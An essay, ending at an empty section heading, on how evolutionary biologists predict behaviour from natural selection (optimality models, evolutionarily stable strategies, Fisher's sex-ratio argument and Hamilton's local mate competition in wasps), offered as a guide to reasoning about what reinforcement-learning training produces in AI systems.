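# Optimality predictions in evolutionary biology as a guide to predicting trained AI systems

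## How does one predict an organism's behaviour from natural selection?

Through natural selection, heritable traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common from one generation to the next. Biologists use natural selection both to explain organisms' traits and to predict their behaviour. They work out which behaviour would leave the most descendants in a given setting, then check whether animals behave that way. Behavioural ecology, which developed around this method in the 1960s and 1970s, has applied it to feeding, fighting, mating and the care of young.

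The reasoning is that if a process favoured X, its products will do X. Some people now reason the same way about AI systems. They expect a model trained by reinforcement learning, which makes its higher-scoring outputs more probable, to end up with whatever tendencies earned high scores. Biologists have tested such inferences for far longer.

Predicting that an organism will do what selection favours relies on several unstated assumptions. The favoured behaviour must have been available, offspring must inherit it, and selection must have had time to spread it. The biologist must also have guessed correctly what selection was favouring. The tools below make these assumptions explicit, so that when a prediction fails, the biologist at least knows which assumptions to check.

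### Fitness and selection

An individual's fitness is its expected contribution to future generations, relative to its rivals. Because fitness measures expected rather than actual contribution, a healthy deer killed by lightning still had high fitness. Biologists define a gene's fitness in the same way.

Natural selection requires individuals to differ in heritable ways that affect fitness. West, Dall and colleagues explain in *Behavioural Ecology in the 21st Century* that, when they do, the traits associated with survival and reproduction accumulate, and organisms come to look as if someone had designed them for their surroundings. They stress the "as if". The argument doesn't require the animal to want descendants or to know what its behaviour is for.

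The arithmetic is short. Suppose a population contains two types, A and B, that breed true, and that A leaves 1.05 offspring for every one that B leaves. If p is the share of A today, its share in the next generation is

p′ = 1.05p / (1.05p + 1 − p).

The ratio of A to B therefore grows by 5% every generation. Starting from 1% of the population, A reaches 99% in about 190 generations, which is a short time in evolutionary terms for most animals. If A's advantage came only from being born near good food, its offspring would not inherit the advantage, and A's share would stay the same apart from chance fluctuations (genetic drift).

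This shows that A will replace B, but not that A is the best thing the animal could be doing. To show that, a biologist has to say what the alternatives were and what fitness each would have given the animal.

### The parts of an optimality model

An optimality model predicts behaviour from three ingredients. The strategy set lists the options open to the animal. The currency is the measurable quantity that the model assumes the animal maximizes in place of fitness, because it is hard to count an animal's descendants over several generations. The constraints are the limits that physics, genetics, development or what the animal can find out place on which options are feasible.

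A hypothetical vole needs 60 kilojoules of food a day and can feed in a meadow, along a hedge or in a wood. The meadow has more food than the wood, but the vole is more exposed to hawks there.

| Feeding place | Energy per hour (kJ) | Deaths per 1,000 hours | Hours needed for 60 kJ | Deaths per 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 12 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Hedge | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Wood | 5 | 0.5 | 12 | 6 |

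If the currency is energy gained per hour, the vole should feed in the meadow. If the currency is the chance of surviving the day with enough to eat, it should feed in the wood, where its daily risk is lowest. But if we add the constraint that the vole can feed for only ten hours a day, it would starve in the wood, and the best remaining choice is the hedge.

The prediction also depends on the strategy set. So far the vole has had to pick one place and stay in it. If it can move during the day, it does better by spending 6 hours 40 minutes in the wood and 3 hours 20 minutes along the hedge. That gives exactly 60 kilojoules at a risk of about 6.7 deaths per 1,000 days, which is lower than the risk of spending the whole day along the hedge.

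So the same vole, facing the same hawks, has four different "optimal" behaviours depending on what the modeller assumed. This is useful when the assumptions come from independent measurements. It's a problem when the modeller picks them after watching the voles, because with enough freedom to choose the currency and constraints, almost any behaviour can be made optimal. The principled defence of revising the model is that our knowledge of an animal's circumstances is always incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* attributes this defence to the strongest version of adaptationism, a disputed family of views that give natural selection the central place in biology. On that version, a mismatch between model and data is a reason to build a new model and doesn't count against selection.

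### When the best choice depends on what others do

The table above is based on a fixed supply of food along the hedge. If every vole in the district moves there, the hedge will soon yield less than 8 kilojoules an hour, and the best option changes. For many behaviours, the best option depends on what other animals do, so a biologist cannot find it by looking at one animal alone.

Fighting is the standard example. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), Maynard Smith and Price asked why animals with dangerous weapons so often fight without using them. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, where a strategy is a rule of behaviour that the animal need not understand. "Hawk" always attacks dangerously. "Mouse" never does, and flees from any opponent that does. They scored reproductive success in points, adding 60 for a win and subtracting 100 for a serious injury.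 A Hawk averaged 80.0 points against a Mouse but lost 19.5 against another Hawk, so whether Hawk is a good strategy depends on how many other Hawks there are.

The two authors' answer was to look for a strategy that holds its own once it is common. They called it an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Write E(I, J) for the expected payoff to an animal playing I against an opponent playing J. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

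1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

When nearly everyone plays I, a rare mutant playing J almost always meets I players. The first condition means that the mutant does worse in those meetings than the residents do, so it dies out. The second condition covers the case where the mutant does exactly as well as the residents. Selection then won't remove it, and it can become more common through drift until mutants regularly meet each other. To resist invasion at that point, I has to do better against J than J does against itself. Maynard Smith's 1982 book, quoted by Cressman and Apaloo, describes an ESS as a strategy that no mutant can invade under natural selection once the whole population has adopted it.

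The simulation shows why ties matter. "Retaliator" fights harmlessly unless attacked, and then strikes back. Retaliator and Mouse both averaged 29.0 points against Retaliator and against Mouse, since neither ever starts a dangerous fight. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS because nothing did better against it, but it fails the second condition of their exact definition, which requires it to outscore Mouse against Mice when the two tie against Retaliators. Because they tie, Mice can become more common by drift. This helps a fifth strategy, "Prober-Retaliator", which occasionally tests its opponent with an attack. It does slightly worse than Retaliator among Retaliators but much better against Mice, so Prober-Retaliator takes over once drift has carried Mice above about 7% of the population.

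An ESS need not be good for the animals that play it, either. "Bully" attacks first but backs down when the opponent keeps fighting back. In a population made up only of Bullies, each contestant averaged 41.5 points, compared with the 29.0 that Retaliators earn from each other. But a single Hawk among Bullies averaged 74.6, so a population of Bullies is not stable. In cases like this, selection favours the strategy that resists replacement, and a prediction based on the interests of the group would be wrong.

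### The phenotypic gambit

The reasoning so far assumes that successful types produce offspring like themselves. But most animals carry two copies of each gene and shuffle them when they reproduce, and their behaviours each depend on many genes. Biologists who make optimality models usually ignore these complications deliberately. Alan Grafen named this assumption the "phenotypic gambit" in 1984 (a phenotype is an organism's observable traits, as opposed to its genes). Osinga and Marshall, in *Strategy and sub-strategy dynamics in an evolutionary game*, describe it as modelling selection as if a single gene, present in one copy, controlled the whole trait. Each type then produces offspring of the same type, and the fittest available type takes over the population.

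Ignoring genetics is a gambit because the modeller gives up realism in the hope of getting something better in return. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, set out the reasoning behind it, which is that feeding behaviour and sex ratios affect reproductive success so directly that selection should eventually overcome any genetic obstacle. West and colleagues defend the gambit by its results. They argue that researchers have generally been able to find explanations that hold across very different species only by setting genetics aside, and that they can add genetics back when a case requires it.

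The gene behind sickle-cell disease comes in a normal and a sickle version. People with two normal copies are vulnerable to malaria, and people with two sickle copies have severe anaemia. People with one of each (heterozygotes) are mostly healthy and have considerable protection against malaria. Where malaria is common, heterozygotes are the fittest type, so the phenotypic gambit predicts a population made up entirely of them.

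Natural selection can't produce a population made up entirely of sickle-cell heterozygotes, even though they have the highest fitness. When two heterozygotes have children, on average half of the children are heterozygotes, a quarter get two normal copies and a quarter get two sickle copies, so inheritance breaks up the best combination every generation. Suppose heterozygotes have fitness 1, people with two normal copies have fitness 1 − s, and people with two sickle copies have fitness 1 − t. The sickle version then settles at a frequency of s/(s + t). With illustrative values of s = 0.1 and t = 0.9, that frequency is 10%, so 81% of newborns have two normal copies, 18% are heterozygotes and 1% have two sickle copies.

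There are few well-documented cases like this one. A rare mutation could also remove the problem by putting both versions of the gene on the same chromosome, which would let the protected type breed true. But that mutation may never occur, and until it does, someone who correctly identifies the fittest type will be badly wrong if they predict that most individuals are of that type.

### Relatives

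An animal also affects the reproduction of others, some of which carry the same genes. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out what this means for selection. The key quantity is relatedness (r), the chance that two individuals share the same version of a gene, over and above the chance for any two members of the population. Clones have an r of 1. Under ordinary two-parent inheritance without inbreeding, r is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for cousins.

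Hamilton's rule is that selection favours a gene for helping when

rb > c,

where c is what the act costs the helper in offspring and b is what the recipient gains. If helping costs one offspring and gives the recipient three more, the condition holds for a full sibling (1.5 > 1) and fails for a cousin (0.375 < 1). Inclusive fitness turns this into an account of a whole individual: it adds up the actor's effects on its own reproduction and, weighted by relatedness, on that of others. For social behaviour, this is the quantity that West and colleagues expect organisms to behave as if they were maximizing.

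Hamilton's rule is simplest when costs and benefits add. Osinga and Marshall modelled a game between relatives in which mutual help may produce an extra benefit, d. When d is zero, helping spreads if r is above c/b and disappears if r is below it, as the rule requires. When d is positive, there is a range of r in which a population of helpers and a population of non-helpers are both stable, so the outcome depends on where the population started. The outcome can also depend on the genetics. The game has two distinct roles, and Osinga and Marshall compared a model in which one gene sets behaviour in both roles with one in which each role has its own gene. Both models had the same stable end points, but equivalent starting populations could reach different ones depending on the model. This failure of the gambit is milder than sickle-cell disease and probably harder to notice.

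Ants, bees and wasps have an inheritance system, called haplodiploidy, that changes the values of r. Females hatch from fertilized eggs and have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. Males hatch from unfertilized eggs and have a single set, from the mother. A male therefore has no father and no sons, and each of his sperm carries his entire genome. The usual values of r for siblings do not apply, so biologists have to calculate them separately for brothers and sisters.

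### What counts as a successful prediction

A prediction can succeed in more or less impressive ways, and it helps to settle the standards before looking at the cases.

The direction of an effect is the easiest thing to predict correctly. The vole model predicts that voles will spend more time under cover if hawks become more common. If they do, that is some support for the model, but a random guess would have had an even chance of being right, and many rival explanations, such as voles learning from frights, predict the same change.

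Getting the quantity right is much harder. Few rival theories would predict that a vole spends 3 hours and 20 minutes a day along the hedge, so a close match deserves more weight, provided that the modeller did not adjust the currency or the constraints to produce it. A population average can also mislead, because it may match the prediction even though hardly any single animal does. Orzack and Sober therefore accept that selection alone is enough to explain a trait only if the quantitative fit is good and there is evidence that it does not vary between individuals within the population.

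A model succeeds most convincingly when it predicts a fact that nobody knew beforehand. If it implies that voles on an island without hawks feed in the open all day, and a biologist then visits such an island for the first time and finds that they do, the modeller cannot have tuned the assumptions to fit. Such a prediction may still give only the direction of an effect, and a precise prediction may be about something every naturalist already knew, so a case can do well on novelty but poorly on precision, or well on precision but poorly on novelty.

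## Why are there about as many sons as daughters?

Most species with separate sexes produce roughly equal numbers of males and females, even though a population with more females could usually grow faster, because one male can fertilize many females. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave the standard explanation in 1930, in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*. His explanation is based on competition between parents within a population, rather than on the population's growth. As with Hawks and Mice, the best choice for one parent depends on what the others do.

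### Fisher's argument

Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males in a generation have as many offspring in total as the females. Members of the rarer sex therefore have more offspring on average.

Suppose 200 males and 800 females produce 1,600 young. The average male has 8 offspring and the average female has 2, so a parent with ten sons can expect 80 grandchildren, while a parent with ten daughters can expect 20. If the tendency to have sons is heritable, it will spread, and males will become more common. With 400 males and 600 females producing the same 1,600 young, the averages are 4 and about 2.7, so sons still have an advantage, but a smaller one. With 500 of each, both average 3.2 and the advantage is gone. If males outnumber females, daughters have more offspring on average, so selection pushes the population back towards equal numbers whichever sex is more common.

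The argument doesn't require monogamy. If 20 of the 200 males father all 1,600 young, those males have 80 each and the other 180 have none, but the average is still 8. A parent can't know which kind of son it will have, so the argument depends only on the average.

Once sons and daughters are equally common in a population, a parent with only sons has, on average, as many grandchildren as a parent with only daughters. Fisher's argument therefore predicts the sex ratio (the proportion of offspring that are male) of a large population, but almost nothing about any one family.

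### Forerunners and algebra

Charles Darwin came close to this argument in the first edition of *The Descent of Man* (1871). He supposed that a species produced too many males, and reasoned that pairs producing fewer males and more females would be "more productive" and would pass on the tendency. He withdrew the argument in the second edition of 1874, writing that it was "safer to leave its solution for the future". Seger and Stubblefield, in *Models of sex ratio evolution*, think Darwin never saw the need to judge parents by how many grandchildren they had. Sober, in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, suggests that Darwin withdrew the argument because it relied on monogamy, which leaves the surplus sex without partners, and he knew of polygamous species, including our own, with roughly even sex ratios.

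Carl Düsing of Jena supplied the missing step in 1883 and 1884 by counting grandchildren. Suppose a population has n males for every female. One mother has b daughters for every son, and another has the reverse mix and the same total. The first mother then has

(1 + bn) / (b + n)

times as many grandchildren as the second. With two males per female and families split three to one, the mother with more daughters has 7/5 as many grandchildren. When n is 1, the expression equals 1 whatever b is. Edwards (2000), in *Carl Dusing (1884) on The Regulation of the Sex-Ratio*, found that the argument became quite well known. Fisher cited neither Düsing nor Darwin's first attempt.

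In 1953 Shaw and Mohler put the argument in terms of genes. Let a parent have m sons and f daughters, in a generation with M males and F females altogether. The males supply half of the next generation's genes and the females supply the other half, so the parent's genetic contribution to its grandchildren's generation is

C = ¼ (m/M + f/F).

Each son adds to C in proportion to 1/M and each daughter in proportion to 1/F. With 200 males and 800 females, a son adds as much to C as four daughters. When M equals F, C depends only on the parent's total number of offspring.

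The equation also shows that selection is strong when the sex ratio is badly skewed and very weak when it is close to equal. In a population that is 20% male, a parent that has only sons makes two and a half times the average contribution. Seger and Stubblefield calculate that at 49% male, a parent with only sons has a 2% advantage, and a parent with equal numbers of sons and daughters is only 0.04% above average.

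### Equal investment, not equal numbers

So far sons and daughters have cost the same to raise. Fisher's main addition to Düsing was to consider what happens when they don't.

Suppose that each parent has 12 units of food, and that a daughter needs 1 unit and a son needs 2. If the sexes are equally common, a typical parent raises four of each. A parent that raises only daughters can raise 12, which gives it half as many grandchildren again, so the tendency to have daughters spreads. It stops spreading when the typical parent raises three sons and six daughters. The average son then has twice as many offspring as the average daughter, which exactly repays his double cost. The prediction is therefore one son for every two daughters, with 6 units spent on each sex. In general, if a son costs c₁ and a daughter costs c₂, the population settles where

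M × c₁ = F × c₂.

Fisher used this to explain why slightly more boys than girls are born. Boys died more often in childhood, so parents invested less in the average boy born, and equal total investment in each sex required more boys. Deaths after children become independent don't affect the predicted ratio at birth. If half of all young adult males die, the survivors have twice as many offspring on average, so a son's expected number of offspring stays the same.

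Seger and Stubblefield report that many studies of bees, wasps and their relatives support the prediction that parents produce fewer offspring of the sex that takes more resources to raise. The evidence from birds is harder to interpret. Weatherhead and Teather, in *Are skewed fledgeling sex ratios in sexually dimorphic birds adaptive*, examined seven species in which one sex is larger. The reported ratios in three of them were potentially consistent with equal investment in sons and daughters. But chicks of the larger sex starve more easily, so a brood that hatched with equal numbers could end up with fewer of them even if the parents did nothing to adjust the ratio.

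### What the argument assumes

Fisher's conclusion holds only under certain conditions. *The extraordinary sex ratios in the splash pool copepod Tigriopus californicus* (Tai, 2014) lists seven, following a 1988 review by Bull and Charnov. The table shows the ones that matter most for the cases in later sections, along with the need for heritable variation.

| Assumption | A case that drops it | Consequence |
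|---|---|---|
| Males compete for mates across the whole population | Wasps whose sons mate where they hatched, often with their sisters | Selection favours more daughters |
| Parents control the sex ratio | Ant colonies in which workers raise their mother's young | Workers gain from a ratio closer to 3:1 in favour of sisters |
| Surroundings and the mother's condition affect sons and daughters equally | Mammals in which a strong mother helps a son more than a daughter | The best ratio differs between mothers |
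| Genes pass fairly to offspring of both sexes | Flies with a "driving" X chromosome | Too many daughters |
| The tendency to have sons or daughters is heritable | Many species with sex chromosomes | Selection has nothing to act on |

Parental control is less essential than Fisher supposed. Bulmer and Bull showed in 1982 that selection also leads to equality when an offspring's own genes determine its sex. Selection then reaches equality twice as fast as when mothers control it, because a tendency that only mothers express is exposed to selection in only half of the parents.

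### The chromosome objection

The near-equal sex ratio, which biologists often present as a success for Fisher's theory, is a weak one by the standards of the previous section, because people knew about the ratio long before they had the theory. In 1710 John Arbuthnot, physician to Queen Anne, published 82 years of London christening records in which boys slightly outnumbered girls every year. He explained the surplus as God's provision for the greater dangers that males face. Fisher's explanation, which also came after the data, is far better.

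Sex chromosomes offer a simpler explanation for mammals and birds. A male mammal has one X and one Y chromosome, and normally half of his sperm carry each. X-bearing sperm produce daughters and Y-bearing sperm produce sons, so about half the offspring are sons whether or not selection currently favours that ratio. In birds the mother has the two different chromosomes, with the same effect. Tai accepts a strong form of this objection to Fisher's theory, that it can't be tested at all in species with sex chromosomes because their families lack the necessary variation.

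Zietsch and colleagues estimated that the heritability of offspring sex ratio in humans is zero, with an upper confidence limit of 0.002, and concluded that Fisher's principle is untenable as an explanation of the human ratio. The estimate implies that the human sex ratio would respond very slowly, if at all, to selection today. But selection may still be the reason fair chromosomes became established or have stayed fair, so a ratio near 50% in humans doesn't show which explanation is right.

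### Starting from a skewed population

A better test is to start with a population that has far more of one sex than the other, in a species where the sex ratio can evolve, and track the ratio over many generations. Fisher's argument predicts a gradual return to equality, while fair segregation of sex chromosomes doesn't.

*Evolution of a balanced sex ratio by frequency-dependent selection in a fish* (Conover and Van Voorhees, 1990) reports an experiment on the Atlantic silverside, a small fish that lives for about a year. Water temperature affects whether a larva becomes male or female, and fish differ genetically in how they respond to it. The researchers kept five populations at constant temperatures for five to six years, which initially produced highly skewed sex ratios. In later generations the rarer sex became more common until each sex made up about half of the population.

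In *An experimental demonstration of Fisher's principle*, Carvalho, Sampaio and colleagues (1998) studied the fruit fly *Drosophila mediopunctata*. Some males of this species carry a driving X chromosome, which ends up in far more than half of their working sperm, so they have mostly daughters. The researchers used this chromosome to set up populations that were only 16% male. After 49 generations, the proportion of males had risen to 32%, because genes on the autosomes (the chromosomes other than X and Y) had shifted reproduction back towards sons. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that reaching 49% would take 330 generations, or 29 years, even though the flies had a great deal of genetic variation.

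Tai tested whether skewed sex ratios return towards 50% from both directions in a tiny crustacean that lives in pools on the Pacific coast. It has no sex chromosomes, and many genes influence its sex. For at least six generations, breeders chose broods under 15% male to found some lines and broods over 85% male to found others. Once the artificial selection stopped, both kinds of line moved back towards 50% male over up to 17 generations, while unselected control lines showed no significant trend. A general advantage of having sons, or of having daughters, can't explain movement in both directions.

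These experiments defend the theory well against the chromosome objection, because they show that selection can restore an even sex ratio in animals with quite different ways of determining sex. They don't show that selection produced the ratio in any particular mammal or bird. They are also better evidence for where the sex ratio ends up than for how fast it gets there. After 49 generations the flies had covered less than half the distance to equality, so a prediction of their sex ratio from Fisher's argument alone would have been far off throughout the experiment.

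Researchers also dispute how exactly the experiments test the theory. Carvalho and colleagues describe theirs as the first to satisfy all of Fisher's assumptions. Basolo (2001), in *The effect of intrasexual fitness differences on genotype frequency stability*, objects that neither they nor Conover and Van Voorhees established that a son and a daughter require equal parental investment. If they don't, the theory predicts equal total investment in sons and daughters, but not equal numbers.

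Basolo studied the southern platyfish, in which three sex chromosomes (W, X and Y) produce three kinds of female and two kinds of male. In some pairings half the offspring are sons, in one a quarter are, and in one all are. In earlier experiments, populations that started with unequal numbers of males and females moved towards equality along the paths that Basolo's simulations had predicted, and laboratory tests found no difference in parental investment between sons and daughters. For the 2001 study Basolo founded two populations of 104 fish, each 50% male. After 28 weeks they were 47% and 49% male, neither significantly different from the 50% that the theory predicted. The genetics behind the sex ratio had still changed considerably, with the share of XX females, which carried a gene for early maturity, rising from 4% to 14% in both populations.

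### Genes that gain from a skewed ratio

The driving X chromosome raises a harder problem, because it spreads by producing the skew that, by Fisher's argument, selection should remove. A male passes his X to all of his daughters and none of his sons, so an X that gets into more of his sperm leaves more copies, and the Y leaves fewer. James (1990), in *Sex-ratio meiotic drive in Drosophila testacea*, found that males with such a chromosome had more than 95% daughters.

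In the earlier population of 200 males and 800 females, a male with a normal X and 20 young has ten sons and ten daughters, and so about 100 grandchildren. If he has a driving X instead, he has one son and 19 daughters, and about 46 grandchildren. Each of his autosomal genes has a one in four chance of reaching each grandchild, so the driving X reduces the gene's expected number of copies among them from 25 to 11.5. His X reaches grandchildren only through his daughters, who each pass it to half of their young, so its expected number of copies rises from 10 to 19.

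Selection therefore favours different sex ratios for different genes in the same male. The driving X spreads as long as this gain outweighs any harm it does to survival and fertility. As it makes males rarer, selection increasingly favours autosomal genes that suppress it. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans* describes this as a conflict within the genome. In Carvalho's flies, the autosomal genes that made males more common again were opposing a driving X. Vaz and Carvalho report in *Evolution of autosomal suppression of the sex-ratio trait in Drosophila* that autosomal genes partly suppress the trait in at least three *Drosophila* species.

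Suppressors may not arise in time to save a population. *Are Drosophila SR drive chromosomes always balanced?* argues that some driving X chromosomes have probably taken over completely and wiped out their populations, and that biologists would have missed these cases because no flies were left to study. In an experiment on stalk-eyed flies, reported in *X chromosome drive is constrained by sexual selection and influences ornament evolution*, the driving X stayed at about the frequency found in the wild when females mated with several males. When the researchers kept the flies in pairs, it spread so quickly that some lines would have died out if they had not limited how skewed the sex ratio of the breeding flies could become.

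## How precisely do wasps match the predicted sex ratio?

Fisher's argument for equal investment in sons and daughters assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population, which isn't true of many small wasps. *Nasonia vitripennis* lays clutches of 20 to 40 eggs on fly pupae. Its sons have reduced wings and can't fly, so they stay where they hatched and mate with the females that emerge there, many of which are their sisters. The daughters then fly away to find new pupae. Biologists call this local mate competition because brothers compete with each other for mates in the patch where they were born.

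A mother wasp that has a patch to herself gains little from a second son. One son may be able to mate with all his sisters, so a second would mostly take matings from the first. An extra daughter would carry the mother's genes to a new patch. In 1967 Hamilton worked out how many sons a mother should have when several mothers share the patch.

### Hamilton's formula

Suppose n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in a patch. One of them makes a proportion x of her eggs male, and the others all use y. Per egg laid, she has 1 − x daughters. Her sons make up a fraction x / [x + (n − 1)y] of the males in the patch, so on average they get that fraction of the matings. If we count her fitness as her daughters plus the females that her sons mate with, it is

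W = (1 − x) + x × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − y)] / [x + (n − 1)y].

To find the evolutionarily stable ratio, r, differentiate W with respect to x, set x and y both equal to r, and look for the point where the slope is zero:

−1 + (1 − r)/r − 1/n − (1 − r)/(nr) = 0.

The four terms are the effects of replacing one daughter with a son. The mother loses a daughter (−1). The new son can expect (1 − r)/r matings, which is the number of females per male. But the patch now has one female fewer, and this mother's sons would have had a 1 in n chance of mating with her. Finally, the new son takes 1/n of his matings from his own brothers. Multiplying by nr and simplifying gives n − 1 − 2nr = 0, so

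r = (n − 1)/(2n).

For two mothers, the formula predicts that one in four offspring will be sons. Suppose each mother lays 20 eggs and scores one point for each daughter and one for each female her sons mate with. If both have ten sons and ten daughters, each scores 20. If one switches to five sons, she has 15 daughters and her sons get a third of the matings with the 25 females, so she scores 23.3. Once both have five sons, each scores 30, and a mother who alone changes to four or six sons drops to about 29.8.

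Wasps need a correction for inbreeding. When a female mates with her brother, her daughters inherit some of her genes through their father as well as from her. Her sons have no father, so she is no more closely related to them than before. Each daughter is therefore worth more to her, relative to a son. If p is the proportion of females that mate with a brother, the stable ratio becomes (n − 1)(2 − p)/(n(4 − p)). When every patch has n mothers and mating within it is random, p is 1/n, and the formula becomes

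r = (n − 1)(2n − 1)/(n(4n − 1)).

| Mothers in the patch (n) | Predicted proportion of sons, simple formula | With inbreeding under haplodiploidy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.214 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.379 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In practice, the zero for a single mother means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters. The formula assumes that every female finds a mate however few males there are, but if the mother had no sons, her daughters would go unmated. The number of sons needed depends on the species and can't be calculated from the formula.

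### Why wasps suit this kind of prediction

Few behaviours are as easy to model as a wasp's choice of sex ratio. The theory predicts a single number, and *The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis* attributes part of the theory's success to that simplicity, because the only trade-off is between a son and a daughter. The mother also controls each egg's sex directly, by fertilizing it or not.

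Biologists can often observe the mating structure too, most easily in the wasps that pollinate figs. One or a few mothers crawl into a fig, lay one egg per flower, and do nothing to rear the young. In many species they die inside. The offspring mate inside the fig before the daughters leave. A researcher who opens the fig can count the dead mothers to get n, then count the sons and daughters.

The sex ratio also strongly affects a mother's fitness. In their review *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, Greeff and Kjellberg (2022) calculated how much a mother would gain by having fewer sons if all the others still laid equal numbers of sons and daughters. A mother alone in a fig would have 80% higher fitness with 10% sons than with 50%. With two mothers in the fig, an appropriate bias toward daughters would raise a mother's fitness by about 23%.

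### How close the numbers come

The proportion of sons very reliably rises with the number of mothers in a fig, as predicted. Greeff and Kjellberg gathered 36 data sets from 25 species of fig wasp. Broods were mostly daughters when a fig had few mothers, and the proportion of sons fell from one-mother to two-mother figs in only two of the 33 data sets that allowed the comparison.

The predicted quantities are less accurate. On average, the proportion of sons was 0.015 below the prediction in broods from two mothers and 0.043 below it in broods from three. For a moderately inbred species, the predictions would be about 0.21 and 0.29, so these are errors of roughly 7% and 15%. The errors were also mostly in the same direction, with 17 of 20 species below the prediction for three mothers.

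Hamilton noticed this shortfall in 1979, when he compared his formula with fig wasps and found that they produced far fewer sons than it predicted. Frank (1985) also found ratios consistently below the quantitative prediction, and wrote that a close match would need further work. Herre (1985) got more encouraging results when he tested the inbreeding correction by comparing species. For the same number of mothers, more inbred species produced a smaller proportion of sons. This is a demanding test because the predicted difference is small. With two mothers, the predicted proportion of sons is 21.4% if half the females in a species mate with a brother, and 18.2% if 86% do. Later genetic work complicated this result by showing that some of Herre's "species" were sets of nearly identical species, so two mothers in the same fig may have belonged to different species and not been rivals.

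In *Nasonia*, researchers can control the number of mothers. Shuker, Reece and colleagues (2004), in *Sib-mating does not lead to facultative sex ratio adjustment*, put five mothers together, for which the formula predicts a sex ratio of 0.379. Females from one Dutch strain averaged 0.424 and those from another 0.304. The midpoint of the two strains is 0.364, which would look like a good match if the strains had not been analyzed separately. The gap between the strains also suggests heritable variation, which shouldn't persist if selection had already brought every female to the best ratio.

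### Mothers who arrive at different times

Hamilton's formula treats all the mothers in a patch alike. In 1980 John Werren, working on *Nasonia*, considered a mother who lays on a pupa where another has already laid. Suppose the first laid 4 sons and 36 daughters. Leaving inbreeding aside, a second mother who adds only five eggs should make them all sons, because they will get five-ninths of the matings with the first mother's 36 daughters. If she adds 40 eggs, she does best with about nine sons. Werren found that the second mother's proportion of sons falls as her share of the eggs rises, as predicted.

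*Sex Ratios under Asymmetrical Local Mate Competition* (Shuker, Pen and colleagues, 2005) reports a harder test. One mother lays on one of two pupae in a patch, and then a second mother lays on the other. By the time the second brood hatches, most of the first mother's daughters have left, but her sons have stayed and compete for the second mother's daughters. The researchers measured how successfully males from each pupa mated with females from the other, put the results into a model and predicted that the second mother should lay 14% sons on the fresh pupa.

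She laid 25.6% (95% confidence interval 23.7% to 27.6%). The model also predicted that a mother who used both pupae would lay only daughters on the fresh one, and mothers didn't do this either.

The model did predict the direction of both effects correctly. Mothers laid a higher proportion of sons on a fresh pupa if another female had already used its neighbour. They also laid a higher proportion of sons on a used pupa if they had a fresh one to lay on as well. The second result is impressive because standard theory predicts that a mother who lays more eggs in a patch should have a smaller proportion of sons. The new model's prediction differs because it accounts for sons on the used pupa hatching early enough to mate with females from both pupae. Shuker and colleagues suggest that the predicted sex ratios may have been off because their laboratory measurements of mating success were biased,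 the mothers knew too little about the first brood, or the model left out something important.

### What a mother can detect

A wasp can respond to the number of rivals only through something she can sense. In *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation*, Shuker and West (2004) found that eggs already on a pupa are an important cue for *Nasonia* mothers. This cue gives a mother little information about what has happened elsewhere in the patch. In *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues used genetic markers to work out which mother had laid which eggs in wild populations. A mother's sex ratio on a pupa followed her share of the eggs on that pupa. The number of mothers in the whole patch, which is the n in Hamilton's formula, had no direct influence.

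Wasps seem unable to use some information that would help them choose a sex ratio. A mother who has mated with her brother is unusually closely related to her daughters, so she should have fewer sons than a mother who has mated with a stranger. With five mothers in a patch, theory predicts that mothers who mated with strangers will have about half sons and mothers who mated with brothers will have only daughters, a difference of about 0.5 in the proportion of sons. The 2004 experiment with five mothers per patch tested this by mating females with brothers or with males from another strain and counting the broods of 373 of them. It found no effect, although it could have detected a difference as small as 0.036. Pooling ten such tests also gave no significant effect.

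One explanation is that females can't recognize their brothers. Another is that any sign of kinship would be unreliable, because a male wasp passes on genes only through daughters. Every male would therefore benefit from being mistaken for a brother, and selection could gradually remove the differences that females would need to tell them apart. In either case, the advantage in the model is real, but it depends on an ability that the wasps don't appear to have.

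### Sons first, then daughters

In many fig wasps, part of the apparent adjustment to rivals comes from the order in which a mother lays her eggs. In *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015) killed mothers of five species after an hour of laying, and 66% to 70% of their offspring were male. Mothers lay most of their sons first, so those that laid for their whole lives had only 14% to 21% sons.

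Laying sons first can produce roughly the predicted pattern even if mothers don't count their rivals. For example, a mother who lays 10 sons and then up to 90 daughters has 10% sons when she is alone. If a second mother of the same kind takes half the flowers, each lays 10 sons and 40 daughters, and the share of sons rises to 20%, close to the predicted 21.4%. A mother who arrives late and finds little room will have mostly sons, which is also roughly what the theory predicts.

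Greeff and Kjellberg argue that selection acts on this laying rule and that the sex ratio results from it. The rule occurs in three genera that last shared an ancestor more than 70 million years ago, so selection may well have maintained it. But it can't produce an exact match everywhere, because figs differ in size and mothers differ in how many eggs they carry. If a fig has room for all the eggs of both mothers, the rule alone doesn't adjust the sex ratio.

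About half of the species studied also lay extra sons when other mothers are present. In one experiment, researchers put an intact female in a fig with females whose egg-laying organs they had cut off. She laid more sons than she would have laid alone, even though the others couldn't lay eggs. In another species, mothers lay extra sons even when the other wasp belongs to a different species, whose sons don't compete with theirs.

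The shortfall in sons may also be partly due to measurement error. The theory predicts the sex ratio among eggs, but researchers usually count adults. In one species, 23% of male larvae died, compared with less than 7% of females. At those rates, a brood that started with 21.4% sons would have about 18% among the adults, a bigger drop than the average shortfall in two-mother figs. Higher male mortality can't yet be a general explanation, because in a related species females die at a higher rate than males.

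### What the errors cost

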